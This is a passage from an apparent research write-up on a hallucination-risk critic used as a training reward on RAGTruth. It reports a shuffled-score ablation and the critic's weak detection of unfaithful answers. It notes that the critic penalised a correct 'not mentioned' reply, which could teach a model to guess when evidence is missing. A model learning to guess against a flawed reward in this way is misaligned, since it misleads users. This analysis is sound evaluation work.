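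The researchers also shuffled the risk scores among the answers in each training batch, which made the penalty random. On RAGTruth, $F_1$ was 44.4 without the critic, 46.2 with shuffled scores and 47.9 with the real ones. About half of the critic's apparent gain therefore occurred even when the scores carried no information about which answers were wrong, perhaps because of chance differences between runs. Recall of the expected answer rose only with the real scores, from 43.8% without the critic to 48.1%. With shuffled scores, it fell to 38.2%.

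The critic is also a much weaker detector than Goodfire's classification probe appeared to be in validation. Its AUC on new TruthfulQA pairs was 0.76, where guessing would give 0.5. It learned to recognise truth, but the task requires faithfulness to the passages. For a question about how a Russian grand duke's wife died, the selected passages did not give the cause, and the model answered "not mentioned". The critic gave this reply a high risk score and lowered its reward, although the reply described the passages correctly. Repeated, such penalties could teach a model to guess when the evidence is missing.
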